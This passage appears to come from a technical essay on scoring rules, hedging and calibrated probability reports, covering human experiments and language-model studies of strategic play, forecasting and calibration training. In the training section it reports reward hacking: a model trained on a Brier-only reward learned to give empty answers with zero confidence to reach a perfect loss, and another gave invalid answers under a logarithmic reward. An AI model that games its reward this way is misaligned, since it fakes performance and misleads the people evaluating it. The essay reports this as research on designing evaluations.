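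The disadvantage of paid methods is not always this clear. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (2021) compared the same three approaches and found no difference in average accuracy when participants reported probabilities that the experimenters had supplied.

Paying people for forecasts may also encourage them to report the beliefs they act on. In *Belief elicitation* (2015), participants stated beliefs about the other player in a simple two-player game. Unpaid answers were as accurate as those from five paid methods, but the paid answers better predicted the participants' own moves.

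### Drifting towards equal probabilities

People may also report probabilities near 0.5 without thinking about their payment. *Compressed Beliefs* (Zihlmann, 2026) models a report as a weighted average of a person's belief and a default that gives equal probability to every category in the question. For a yes-or-no question, the default is 0.5.

To test this, he asked 101 people how likely they were to rank first in a group of four. Those who divided their probability between "first" and "not first" gave first place 38% on average, while those who divided it among all four ranks gave it only 22%. People were assigned to the two groups at random, so the groups should have held similar beliefs. The default was 25 points higher in the first group and the average report was 16 points higher, so Zihlmann's formula gives the default a weight of about 0.64. It then puts the underlying belief at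 about 17%, below both groups' average reports.

The change in wording alone couldn't rule out hedging, because with four categories the minimax report under the Brier score also falls from 50% to 25%, and cautious players would move in the same direction. But Zihlmann did not show participants how their reports would affect their chances of payment, so it is harder to attribute the change to a calculated hedge.

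The effect was much smaller in his version of the urn task, where changing the default raised the average report only from 46% to 50%. Any correction for drift would therefore have to be estimated separately for each kind of question.

### Worst-case reasoning in language models

In *LLM Strategic Reasoning* (NeurIPS 2025), Jia, Yuan and colleagues tested language models on 13 games in which each player chooses an action from a table of payoffs. Each model played each game 30 times. The researchers estimated each model's depth of reasoning from its choices, using a version of the cognitive hierarchy that allows for mistakes.

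Researchers also examined the reasoning that three leading models produced before choosing. They sorted these traces by style, using fixed criteria and without knowing which model wrote each one. Several people sorted some of the same traces to check whether they agreed.

| Model | Main style of reasoning | Depth in the competitive game | Depth in the cooperative game | Depth in the mixed-motive game |
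|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | Chooses the option with the best worst case | 4.74 | 2.80 | 0.14 |
| o3-mini | Predicts the opponent, sometimes falls back on the worst case | 1.31 | 3.55 | 3.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Works out what the opponent would want to do | 0.08 | 3.55 | 2.72 |

Worst-case reasoning suited the competitive game, where one player's gain was the other's loss. GPT-o1 used it almost everywhere, sometimes even assuming that the opponent wanted to lower its payoff. DeepSeek-R1 assumed that opponents would pursue their own payoffs, which worked well when the players' interests aligned but left it poorly prepared for an adversary.

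The cooperative game shows the difference most clearly. In Jia and colleagues' example, both players get 8 if they both choose the first option, and both get 5 if they both choose the second. If they choose differently, the player who chose the first option gets 0 and the other gets 7. The second option guarantees at least 5, which was GPT-o1's stated reason for preferring it. A player who maximises expected payoff should choose the first option only if the other player is more than five-sixths likely to do the same.

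Jia and colleagues also attribute GPT-o1's low depth in the mixed-motive game to excessive caution, but this explanation is doubtful. Their example of such a game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting has the better worst case and gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. A player who correctly followed the worst-case rule would therefore make the same choice as one who predicted the opponent, so the depth estimate should be high.

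In all of these games, the models chose actions. They did not report probabilities and were not scored by the Brier loss. GPT-o1's rule would lead to a report of 0.5 in the prediction game, but a model might not apply that rule there. The three models date from late 2024 and early 2025, several generations ago, so current models may not share their styles.

### Predicting different opponents

Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, looked more closely at whether models form expectations about an opponent and choose accordingly. When told how many steps ahead an opponent would think, most of the models could find the best reply, even when the number was large. Many of the mistakes in the beauty contest were arithmetic errors.

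The models also expected different behaviour from different opponents. In a beauty contest, OpenAI's o3 typically reasoned two steps ahead against a human but went straight to the equilibrium against another language model. DeepSeek-R1 typically reasoned two steps ahead against a human and three against a language model, and chose the equilibrium against an expert. The researchers inferred these expectations from the models' choices and written reasoning. This evidence shows that the models distinguished between opponents, but not that their predictions were accurate.

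The models were more predictable than players at equilibrium would be. In one game, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 units of money and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one unit less than the other gets a bonus of 20. Every choice has a reply that beats it, so equilibrium players choose randomly from 15 to 20. The models instead kept choosing one number or a small set. Raising the setting that controls randomness in their output made little difference.

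Equal probabilities would therefore be a poor forecast of such a model's move if earlier games had shown which number it chooses most often. The equilibrium describes how players should randomise, but a player predicting an opponent's move needs to know how that opponent actually plays.

### What models know about an opponent

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) reports experiments that involve stated probabilities. Three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, played repeated two-action games. In one set of games, the opponent chose each action with a fixed probability that the model had to infer from past rounds.

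The researchers asked the model to estimate that probability. They calculated a second estimate by applying a linear formula to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the game history. They had trained the formula on other games in which they knew the correct answer. They measured the error of each estimate by its distance from the true probability. The square of that distance is the regret in the prediction game.

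The estimates from the activations were more accurate than the models' answers, so the activations contained information about the opponents that the answers did not reflect. In some of the games that Sobotka and colleagues tested, the answers were hardly better than always giving the most common or average value.

The researchers chose the formula that best recovered the right answer from the models' activations, so it shows what information was available but not whether the models were using it. The result therefore doesn't establish that the models held accurate beliefs and withheld them. For an opponent with a fixed strategy, a similar formula based only on the record of moves did nearly as well, because the task amounts to counting. When the models had to work out an equilibrium from the payoffs, a formula based on the raw information was close to chance, while the activations still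 contained a useful estimate.

The models had more trouble when a prediction required several steps. When they had to match the opponent's moves to one of two known strategies, the formula identified the right opponent more than 75% of the time for the larger models. Accuracy fell below 65% when each opponent used different strategies in two kinds of rounds. The models also adjusted their estimates too little in later rounds. A player who updates too little stays close to the starting estimate, and if that estimate was 0.5, the reports will look like hedging.

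### Acting on a prediction

A model can also choose badly even when it predicts well. Sobotka and colleagues calculated that if each model had chosen the best reply to the estimate in its activations, its expected payoff would have been higher in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 achieved only about a third of the possible improvement over random play, and the best reply to its internal estimate would have added nearly all of the rest. The models also failed to make full use of the estimates they stated in words.

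Part of the problem was a bias toward the letter A. When the best action was called A, the models often gave it a probability above 0.9, but they were much less reliable when the best action was called B. Putting the estimate into the prompt reduced this bias but did not consistently raise the models' payoffs.

In the newer GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between stated beliefs and choices largely disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three. An experimenter who judged the older models only by their moves would have underestimated how much information they had about their opponents. In the prediction game, the report is the action, so a model has no separate move to get wrong, but it can still fail to turn its information into an accurate number.

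None of these failures is deliberate hedging, which would require a model to moderate its report because of how the score works. Sobotka and colleagues asked for estimates without offering a score that rewarded caution, so hedging probably doesn't explain the inaccurate answers. According to its written reasoning, GPT-o1 did choose cautiously on purpose, but it was choosing actions and often had not made a prediction to depart from. The forecasting tests by Xie and colleagues, which asked for probabilities, are closer to the scored game.

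The method used by Danz and colleagues could test for hedging more directly. An experimenter would tell a model the counterpart's exact probability, say 0.9, and ask for a report, with and without an explanation of the Brier loss. If the model reports 0.9 without the explanation and 0.6 with it, it formed the belief but changed its report when given the explanation. If it reports 0.6 both times, the scoring rule is probably not the reason for the lower number.

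## What a score shows when players may hedge

An evaluator who tells the player the counterpart's exact probability can see whether the player changes it before reporting. In an ordinary prediction game, the evaluator sees only the reports, the counterpart's choices and the losses. Suppose four players all report 0.5:

- The first knows nothing about the counterpart.
- The second has studied the counterpart and concluded that A and B are equally likely.
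- The third believes that A has a probability of 0.9 but wants to limit the worst possible loss.
- The fourth also believes 0.9 but earns a reward for any average loss of 0.25 or less.

A player who reports 0.5 in every round loses 0.25 each time, whether they correctly believe the probability is 0.5, are ignorant, are cautious or are paid to play safe. The score therefore can't distinguish these four players. The opponent's choices help a little. If the opponent chooses A in 90 of 100 rounds, the evaluator can rule out the player who correctly believed 0.5, but not the other three. The score depends on both what players know and how they turn that knowledge into reports.

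Other reports are ambiguous too. A player might report 0.6 because they believe 0.6, because they believe 0.9 and have capped their worst-case loss at 0.36, or because they know only that p is between 0.6 and 0.9 and want to minimise the worst expected loss. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues prove in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* that under any continuous, strictly proper rule, a player who minimises the worst expected loss reports a single point of the credal set, so the evaluator learns nothing about how wide the set is.

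Some moderate reports result from a limited choice of values rather than from caution. If the evaluator accepts only 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a player who believes the probability is 0.65 does best to report 0.5, the nearest permitted value. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of rewards, a language model limited to a few confidence values does best with the value just above or just below its actual chance of being right.

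Evaluators also sometimes record outcomes incorrectly. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem for forecasting data. If the evaluator records the wrong action in 5% of rounds, an action A with a true probability of 0.9 will appear in the record 86% of the time, so a player who knows the error rate should report 0.86.

### Skill, confidence and luck

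Suppose a player names the counterpart's action correctly 65% of the time and gives the named action a probability of 0.9. The average loss is

0.65 × 0.01 + 0.35 × 0.81 = 0.29.

A player who knows nothing and reports 0.5 loses 0.25, so a ranking by average loss puts that player first. If the skilled player reported 0.65 instead, their average loss would be 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275, which is 0.0225 lower than the ignorant player's.

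A lead that small takes many rounds to detect. With a report of 0.65, the player loses 0.1225 when right and 0.4225 when wrong, so the loss in a single round has a standard deviation of about 0.143. The standard error of the average loss is 0.143 divided by the square root of the number of rounds, so the expected lead of 0.0225 equals two standard errors after about 160 independent rounds. Even then, the observed lead will fall short of two standard errors about half the time. The evaluator needs about 330 rounds for an 80% chance of observing a lead of at least two standard errors.

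| What the evaluator wants to show | Average difference per round | Rounds until it equals two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| The player names the right action more than half the time | 0.15 | 40 |
| Reporting 0.65 is better than reporting 0.9 | 0.0625 | 60 |
| Reporting 0.65 is better than reporting 0.5 | 0.0225 | 160 |
| Reporting 0.9 is worse than reporting 0.5 | 0.04 | 360 |

When a player is right 65% of the time and reports 0.65, an evaluator needs a quarter as many rounds to show that the player has some skill as to show that the reports score better than 0.5. Reports of 0.65 score better only if the player is right more than 57.5% of the time, the midpoint between 50% and 65%. The player's accuracy is 15 percentage points above 50% but only 7.5 above 57.5%, and halving a difference quadruples the number of rounds needed to detect it.

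Over ten rounds, the player who honestly reports 0.65 beats a constant 0.5 only about 75% of the time. The overconfident player beats it about 26% of the time, but scores much better when lucky. If 20 overconfident players with the same skill each play a separate ten-round match, there is about an 83% chance that at least one of them is right nine or more times, for an average loss of 0.09 or less. A player who always reports 0.65 can't do better than 0.1225, even with ten correct calls.

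An evaluator who picks the top scorer from many players is running a winner-take-all contest, even without offering a prize. Paleka and colleagues warn that choosing a language model for its top score on a forecasting benchmark can create such a contest. They quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who said, "I tried to deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning".

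Paleka and colleagues are most concerned about questions that share a hidden cause. A model that must forecast many political events in 2025 using only information from before the 2024 US election could assume that one candidate will win and answer every question accordingly. If that assumption is right, the model will score well on all of them. They don't know whether current models do this, but a model with such a bias could reach the top of a ranking without deliberately gambling.

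A match against one counterpart can have the same problem. Suppose there are two equally likely types of counterpart, one who chooses A 90% of the time and one who chooses it 10% of the time, and the player gets no feedback between rounds. A player who always reports a 0.9 probability of A has an expected loss of 0.09 per round against the first type and 0.73 against the second. After a hundred rounds, the evaluator can clearly tell which type the counterpart was, but has tested the player's guess about the type only once. To measure skill at reading counterparts, the evaluator needs many counterparts, just as Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters on several separate periods.

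### Comparing scores from different games

The evaluator also has to compare players on the same counterparts. In Hoessly's simulation, forecasts that overstated every patient's risk of osteoporosis by 0.1 typically scored 0.064, while perfect forecasts of smoking scored 0.168 (lower is better). Osteoporosis was easier to predict because only 7% of patients had it.

A good forecaster can score worse than someone who forecasts the overall frequency every time. When Hoessly spread the true probabilities evenly between 0 and 0.2, a forecaster who knew each one exactly scored worse than this constant forecast in 6% of samples of 300 events. A score close to the constant forecast's may therefore mean that the player knows little, that the true probabilities are all similar, or that the sample is too small.

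Some kinds of event also influence an average score more than others. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, half of the questions have a 50% base rate and half have a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the other questions has an average loss of 0.125. A forecaster who has no skill on the rare events but cuts the loss on the other questions from 0.25 to 0.15 has a lower average loss, about 0.10. In the prediction game, the average is likewise a poor measure of a player's ability to spot the rare moves of a predictable counterpart.

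### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the average Brier loss into three parts. The first is the calibration score described earlier, and the other two come from splitting the refinement score. For the group of rounds with report q, let w be its share of all rounds and f the frequency with which the counterpart chose A. The refinement score is the average of f(1 − f) across groups. If F is the overall frequency of A, that average is F(1 − F) minus the average of (f − F)², so

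average loss = average of (q − f)² − average of (f − F)² + F(1 − F),

where each average weights the groups by w. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives this derivation in full. The first term is the calibration score, or calibration error. The second is the resolution, which is large when A is common after some reports and rare after others. The third is the uncertainty, which depends only on the counterpart's choices and equals the loss from reporting F every time.

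Below, the player who is right 65% of the time names each action equally often, against a counterpart who chooses A half the time.

| Reports | Frequency of A | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 or 0.1, right 65% of the time | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.0225 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
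| 0.65 or 0.35, right 65% of the time | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.25 | 0.2275 |
| 0.55 or 0.45, right 65% of the time | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0225 | 0.25 | 0.2375 |

A constant report of 0.5 has no resolution, whatever the opponent does. Only its calibration differs between the first two rows, although the player did the same thing in both matches.

The last three rows have the same resolution because the reports separate the rounds equally well. The player who reports 0.55 or 0.45 may be hedging, and calibeating could recover the hidden information. But the decomposition can't show why a player was too moderate, because someone who believed 0.55 would have the same row as someone who believed 0.65 and hedged.

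*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast useful if its resolution exceeds its calibration error, because its average loss is then lower than that of the constant forecast F. The overconfident player has the same resolution as the two players who pass this test, but fails it because of a larger calibration error.

An evaluator who considers calibration but not resolution may choose the wrong forecaster. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope. One of them does, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites and 0.5% to each of the rest. One of the five favourites wins, a frequency of 20% rather than the forecast 10%, so the second forecaster is less well calibrated. But their average Brier loss is 0.0085, compared with 0.0099 for the first,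 because the gain in resolution outweighs the calibration error.

Resolution can't replace the average loss either. A player who reports 0.35 whenever A has a 65% chance, and 0.65 whenever it has a 35% chance, has the same resolution as an honest player. If evaluators rewarded resolution alone, players could use any numbers as labels.

If every report is different, each group contains only one round, so f is always 0 or 1. Resolution then equals uncertainty, and even a poor player appears to separate the rounds perfectly. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) explains that putting similar reports into bins avoids this problem, but the decomposition then describes the binned reports, not the originals. Isotonic regression is an alternative that fits a curve in which the frequency of A never falls as the report rises.

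Small groups also exaggerate resolution, because the frequency of A varies between them by chance. If reports are unrelated to the choices of an opponent who picks A half the time, the average apparent resolution is 0.25(K − 1)/n for K different reports in n rounds. With ten different reports and 100 rounds, this is 0.0225, the same as the true resolution of the player who is right 65% of the time. An evaluator should use few groups and many rounds, and report the uncertainty in each component.

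### Scores as training rewards

Developers can also use scores to train language models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. When the reward is a proper scoring rule, it shapes the probabilities the model reports as well as evaluating them.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to answer questions and to state how confident they were in each answer. If q is the confidence and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

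y − (q − y)².

The first term is necessary because the model chooses its answer as well as its confidence. If the reward were only the Brier term, the model could give an answer that was certain to be wrong, state a confidence of 0 and lose nothing. With both terms, a model that has a chance p of being right and honestly reports q = p has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly.

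In one test, a model that had already been trained to answer correctly was trained further without the correctness term. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Its accuracy was zero, but its Brier loss was 0.00, the best possible score.

The logarithmic rule can cause a similar failure even with the correctness term. It penalizes uncertain answers so heavily that a model with less than about a 65% chance of being right would score better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues demonstrated this in a small prediction game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, but it could also give an invalid answer. It predicted 34.4% of draws correctly with the Brier reward, but gave the invalid answer nearly every time with the logarithmic reward. The logarithmic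 reward did not cause this collapse when they trained on ordinary questions.

Their main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and 20,000 questions from the HotpotQA dataset that require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. The table compares the combined reward with a reward for correctness only. Calibration error here is the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across ten bins.

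| | Correctness reward only | Correctness and Brier reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Brier loss on HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Calibration error on HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy on six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error on six other datasets | 0.46 | 0.21 |

Most of the improvement on HotpotQA came from removing overconfidence. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62.1% confidence would have had a Brier loss of about 0.235. The trained model's loss of 0.21 is only about 0.025 lower, so its confidence only weakly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

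### Comparing five proper rules

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (August 2026) compared five strictly proper rules as training rewards, changing only the reward between runs. They trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events and tested it on 965 others, with five forecasts per question. Two of the rules came from a family that can give errors more weight in chosen parts of the probability scale. Beta(2,8) stresses low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) stresses those near 0.5.

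The last column below gives the chance that an event that happened had a higher forecast than one that did not.

| Training reward | Brier loss | Calibration error | Correct ranking of two events |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.186 | 0.110 | 72.5% |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 74.1% |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 75.1% |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 73.5% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 73.7% |
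| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 73.7% |

In the test set, 28.5% of the events happened, so a constant forecast of 0.285 would have lost about 0.204. This is a better benchmark than the 0.25 lost by always forecasting 0.5. The untrained model beat the 0.204 benchmark by 0.018 and the Brier-trained model beat it by 0.039.

The differences between the best rules are small. The Brier-trained model had the lowest Brier loss in the main comparison, by 0.0005. But when Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times for each of the top two rules, the logarithmic reward did slightly better on average, 0.1651 against 0.1662. Models trained with the two rules ranked events equally well.

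A statistical model of the forecasts suggests that both rewards improved them, but the Brier reward did more to increase useful information and the logarithmic reward did more to reduce random variation. This difference persisted in the repeated runs. Two forecasters with almost the same score can therefore have different weaknesses, even if neither hedges.

The way training uses the reward can also change the scoring rule's incentives. Turtel and colleagues generated eight forecasts for each training question and subtracted the group's average reward from each forecast's reward. All eight were scored against the same outcome, so the subtraction doesn't change which forecast is best on average. A common version of the method also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, but they left this step out to preserve the rule's incentives.

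When the forecasts in a group are close together, that division would make a proper scoring rule reward exaggeration. Moving a forecast up from q improves the Brier reward at a rate of 2(1 − q) if the event happens and worsens it at a rate of 2q if it doesn't. The standard deviations are proportional to these rates, so dividing by them makes the gain and the loss equal. A model would then gain from raising its forecast whenever the event was more likely than not, even if the forecast was already too high.

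Neither study found hedging, but neither tested for it. Damani and colleagues checked whether their model had settled on a single confidence level and found that its stated confidence covered the whole range, with many values between 0.4 and 0.8. Those moderate values aren't evidence of hedging, because many of the questions were missing information.

The low calibration error on HotpotQA makes it unlikely that the model consistently reported less confidence than its accurate internal estimates, but it doesn't rule out hedging. A model that accurately estimated a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and 34% on the other half could report 62% every time and be perfectly calibrated. On unfamiliar datasets, the main remaining problem was overconfidence. The model's confidence in incompatible answers to the same question often added up to more than 100%.

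Turtel and colleagues found that training moved many forecasts towards lower probabilities, which makes sense when most events don't happen. To tell whether the model was hedging, they would have needed separate evidence of what it believed.

### Counterparts with known probabilities

An evaluator who programs the counterpart knows p, and so can compare reports by their expected loss, which avoids the noise from the counterpart's choices. When p is 0.65, a report of 0.65 has an expected loss 0.0225 lower than a report of 0.5. The evaluator can calculate this difference without waiting 160 rounds for the lead to emerge.

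An evaluator who knows an event's true probability still doesn't know what the player believes, so the evaluator can add some rounds in which the player is told the probability before reporting, as in Danz and colleagues' urn experiment. If the player consistently reports 0.6 after being told 0.75, a report of 0.6 in an ordinary round may also reflect a belief of 0.75.

This correction has two limits. If a player reports 0.5 whatever probability they are told, the evaluator has nothing to convert. A player may also be cautious only when the probability is unknown. For example, someone who minimises their worst expected loss will report 0.75 when told that p is 0.75, because no other value is possible, but may report 0.5 in an ordinary round, where p is unknown.

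### Changing the safe report

A sincere player's report doesn't depend on which proper rule the evaluator uses, but a cautious player's can. Schervish and colleagues give an example in which a player who reports probability q for A loses 1 − 3q² + 2q³ if the counterpart chooses A and 2q³ if the counterpart chooses B. This rule is strictly proper, so a sincere player who believes 0.5 reports 0.5, as under the Brier rule. But the two losses are equal at q = 0.577, so a player who knows nothing and minimises the worst-case loss reports 0.577, compared with 0.5 under the Brier rule.

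Bonuses can move the safe report much further and leave the rule proper. If the player earns 1 minus the Brier loss, a bonus of 1 for A moves the safe report to 0, and the same bonus for B moves it to 1. The evaluator can try each version with similar counterparts:

| Player | No bonus | Bonus if A | Bonus if B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes 0.5 and maximises expected payment | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Knows only that p is between 0.2 and 0.8 and maximises the worst expected payment | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
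| Believes 0.5 and is risk-averse, with θ = 3.47 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Considers only the worst outcome | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The first player can be identified because the bonuses don't change their reports. The second player's reports under the two bonuses reveal both ends of the interval, but the third player gives the same reports while holding a definite belief. The evaluator can tell these two apart by paying both the score and the bonus in lottery tickets, which removes the effect of risk aversion. The fourth player gives the same reports whatever they believe, so the bonuses show that the player is cautious but not what they believe.

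The test may miss some hedging. In Armantier and Treich's study, bonuses changed participants' reports less than the theory predicts, so a player whose reports stay the same might still be cautious. For a language model, a bonus that appears only in the prompt works only if the model responds to such incentives. A bonus in the training reward has no effect under Turtel and colleagues' method, because every forecast in a group receives the same bonus and the subtraction removes it.

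The evaluator can also multiply all the payments by the same factor. A change in the reports would suggest risk aversion, but a player who minimises worst-case loss gives the same report at any scale.

### Forced choices at different prices

A player who must name A or B can't hedge with an answer in between. In the earlier example, 40 rounds of forced choices were enough to detect skill. But a single forced choice doesn't show how confident the player is.

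The evaluator can learn more by varying the stakes. Suppose a ticket costs t and pays 1 if the counterpart chooses A. A player who maximises expected profit buys it whenever their belief is above t, so the highest price they accept reveals the belief. If the price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and the player buys at every price up to q, the average profit is

qy − q²/2 = ½[y − (q − y)²].

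This is Damani and colleagues' training reward, apart from the factor of one half. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward by averaging over different levels of tolerance for errors. A Brier score therefore summarises how well a player's probabilities would work across many decisions with different stakes.

Refusing to buy is still a safe choice. A player who knows only that p is between 0.7 and 0.9, and who judges each offer by its worst expected profit, will pay up to 0.7 for a ticket on A and up to 0.1 for a ticket on B. These limits add up to 0.8, which is less than 1 by the width of the interval. For a risk-neutral player with a definite belief, they would add up to 1. The evaluator should offer only one kind of ticket in a round, because if both were on offer at 0.4, even a player who knew nothing could buy one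 of each and make a certain profit of 0.2.

Another approach is to choose a score that meteorologists call equitable, meaning that every constant forecast has the same expected score, given how often the event usually happens. Jolliffe and Stephenson argued that a proper score for probabilities can't be equitable. Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, show that it can be if the score doesn't have to change smoothly with the forecast.

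For a counterpart who usually chooses A 80% of the time, one such rule assigns a loss of 0.8 if the report is above 0.8 and B happens, a loss of 0.2 if the report is 0.8 or less and A happens, and no loss otherwise. Every constant report then has an expected loss of 0.16. The rule is proper but not strictly proper, because the loss depends only on the outcome and whether the report is above 0.8. Players can also play it safe by reporting 0.5, which never loses more than 0.2.

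Taggart and Loveday also warn that any score used to choose or tune a forecasting system can improve either because the system has better information or because the system has shifted towards behaviour that the score rewards.

### Asking for an interval

A player who reports 0.5 out of ignorance could instead report an interval of 0 to 1 for p, while one who had studied the opponent might report 0.48 to 0.52. But it is hard to give players a reason to state their intervals honestly.

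Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, prove that no fixed scoring rule can give players an incentive to report their honest intervals, if an honest interval must be at least as good as any other report for every probability p inside it. If one player's honest interval is 0.5 to 0.7 and another's is 0.6 to 0.8, neither interval can score better than the other for any p from 0.6 to 0.7, so their expected scores must be equal there. An expected score is a straight line in p, and two straight lines that agree at more than one point are the same line. The two intervals must therefore earn the same score whichever action the counterpart takes. The interval from 0 to 1 overlaps with every other interval, so by the same argument all intervals must earn the same score, and players gain nothing by choosing the honest one.

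Singh and colleagues get around this by adding randomness. In a simple version for the prediction game, the player states an interval from a to b. The evaluator then draws a random number λ between 0 and 1 and scores the point a + λ(b − a) with the Brier rule. The player doesn't know λ in advance, so both ends of the interval matter.

This works if the player uses the same λ to settle their own uncertainty. When λ is 0.5, for example, the player must treat the midpoint of their interval as the probability. A player who instead minimises their worst expected loss can do better by misreporting the interval. If they know that p is between 0.7 and 0.9, stating that interval exposes them to a random report, and the randomness adds to a squared-error loss. They do better by stating a zero-width interval at 0.7. The method can therefore fail with the cautious players whose intervals the evaluator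 wants to know.

Schervish and colleagues propose asking players for every report they would be willing to make. For players who accept any report that is best for at least one probability in their credal set, this list is the credal set itself. Players who minimise the worst expected loss accept only one report, so their lists provide no more information than an ordinary forecast.

### Paying for the score instead of the rank

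Paying each player for their own score, with no prize for coming first and no pass mark, avoids the distortions that contests and thresholds create. Risk aversion can still distort players' reports unless the evaluator pays in lottery tickets.

If the counterpart is a program, the evaluator can also base the player's payment on the expected loss at the true p, which removes the luck of the counterpart's final choice. The player in the earlier example thinks there is a 60% chance that the counterpart chooses A with probability 0.9 and a 40% chance that it does so with probability 0.3, so the honest report is 0.66. If the evaluator pays 1 minus the actual Brier loss, the player gets about 0.88 if the counterpart chooses A and about 0.56 if it doesn't. If the evaluator pays 1 minus the expected loss, the player gets about 0.85 if p is 0.9 and about 0.66 if p is 0.3.

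The smaller gap gives a risk-averse player less reason to hedge, but still some, because a report of 0.5 scores 0.75 against either type.
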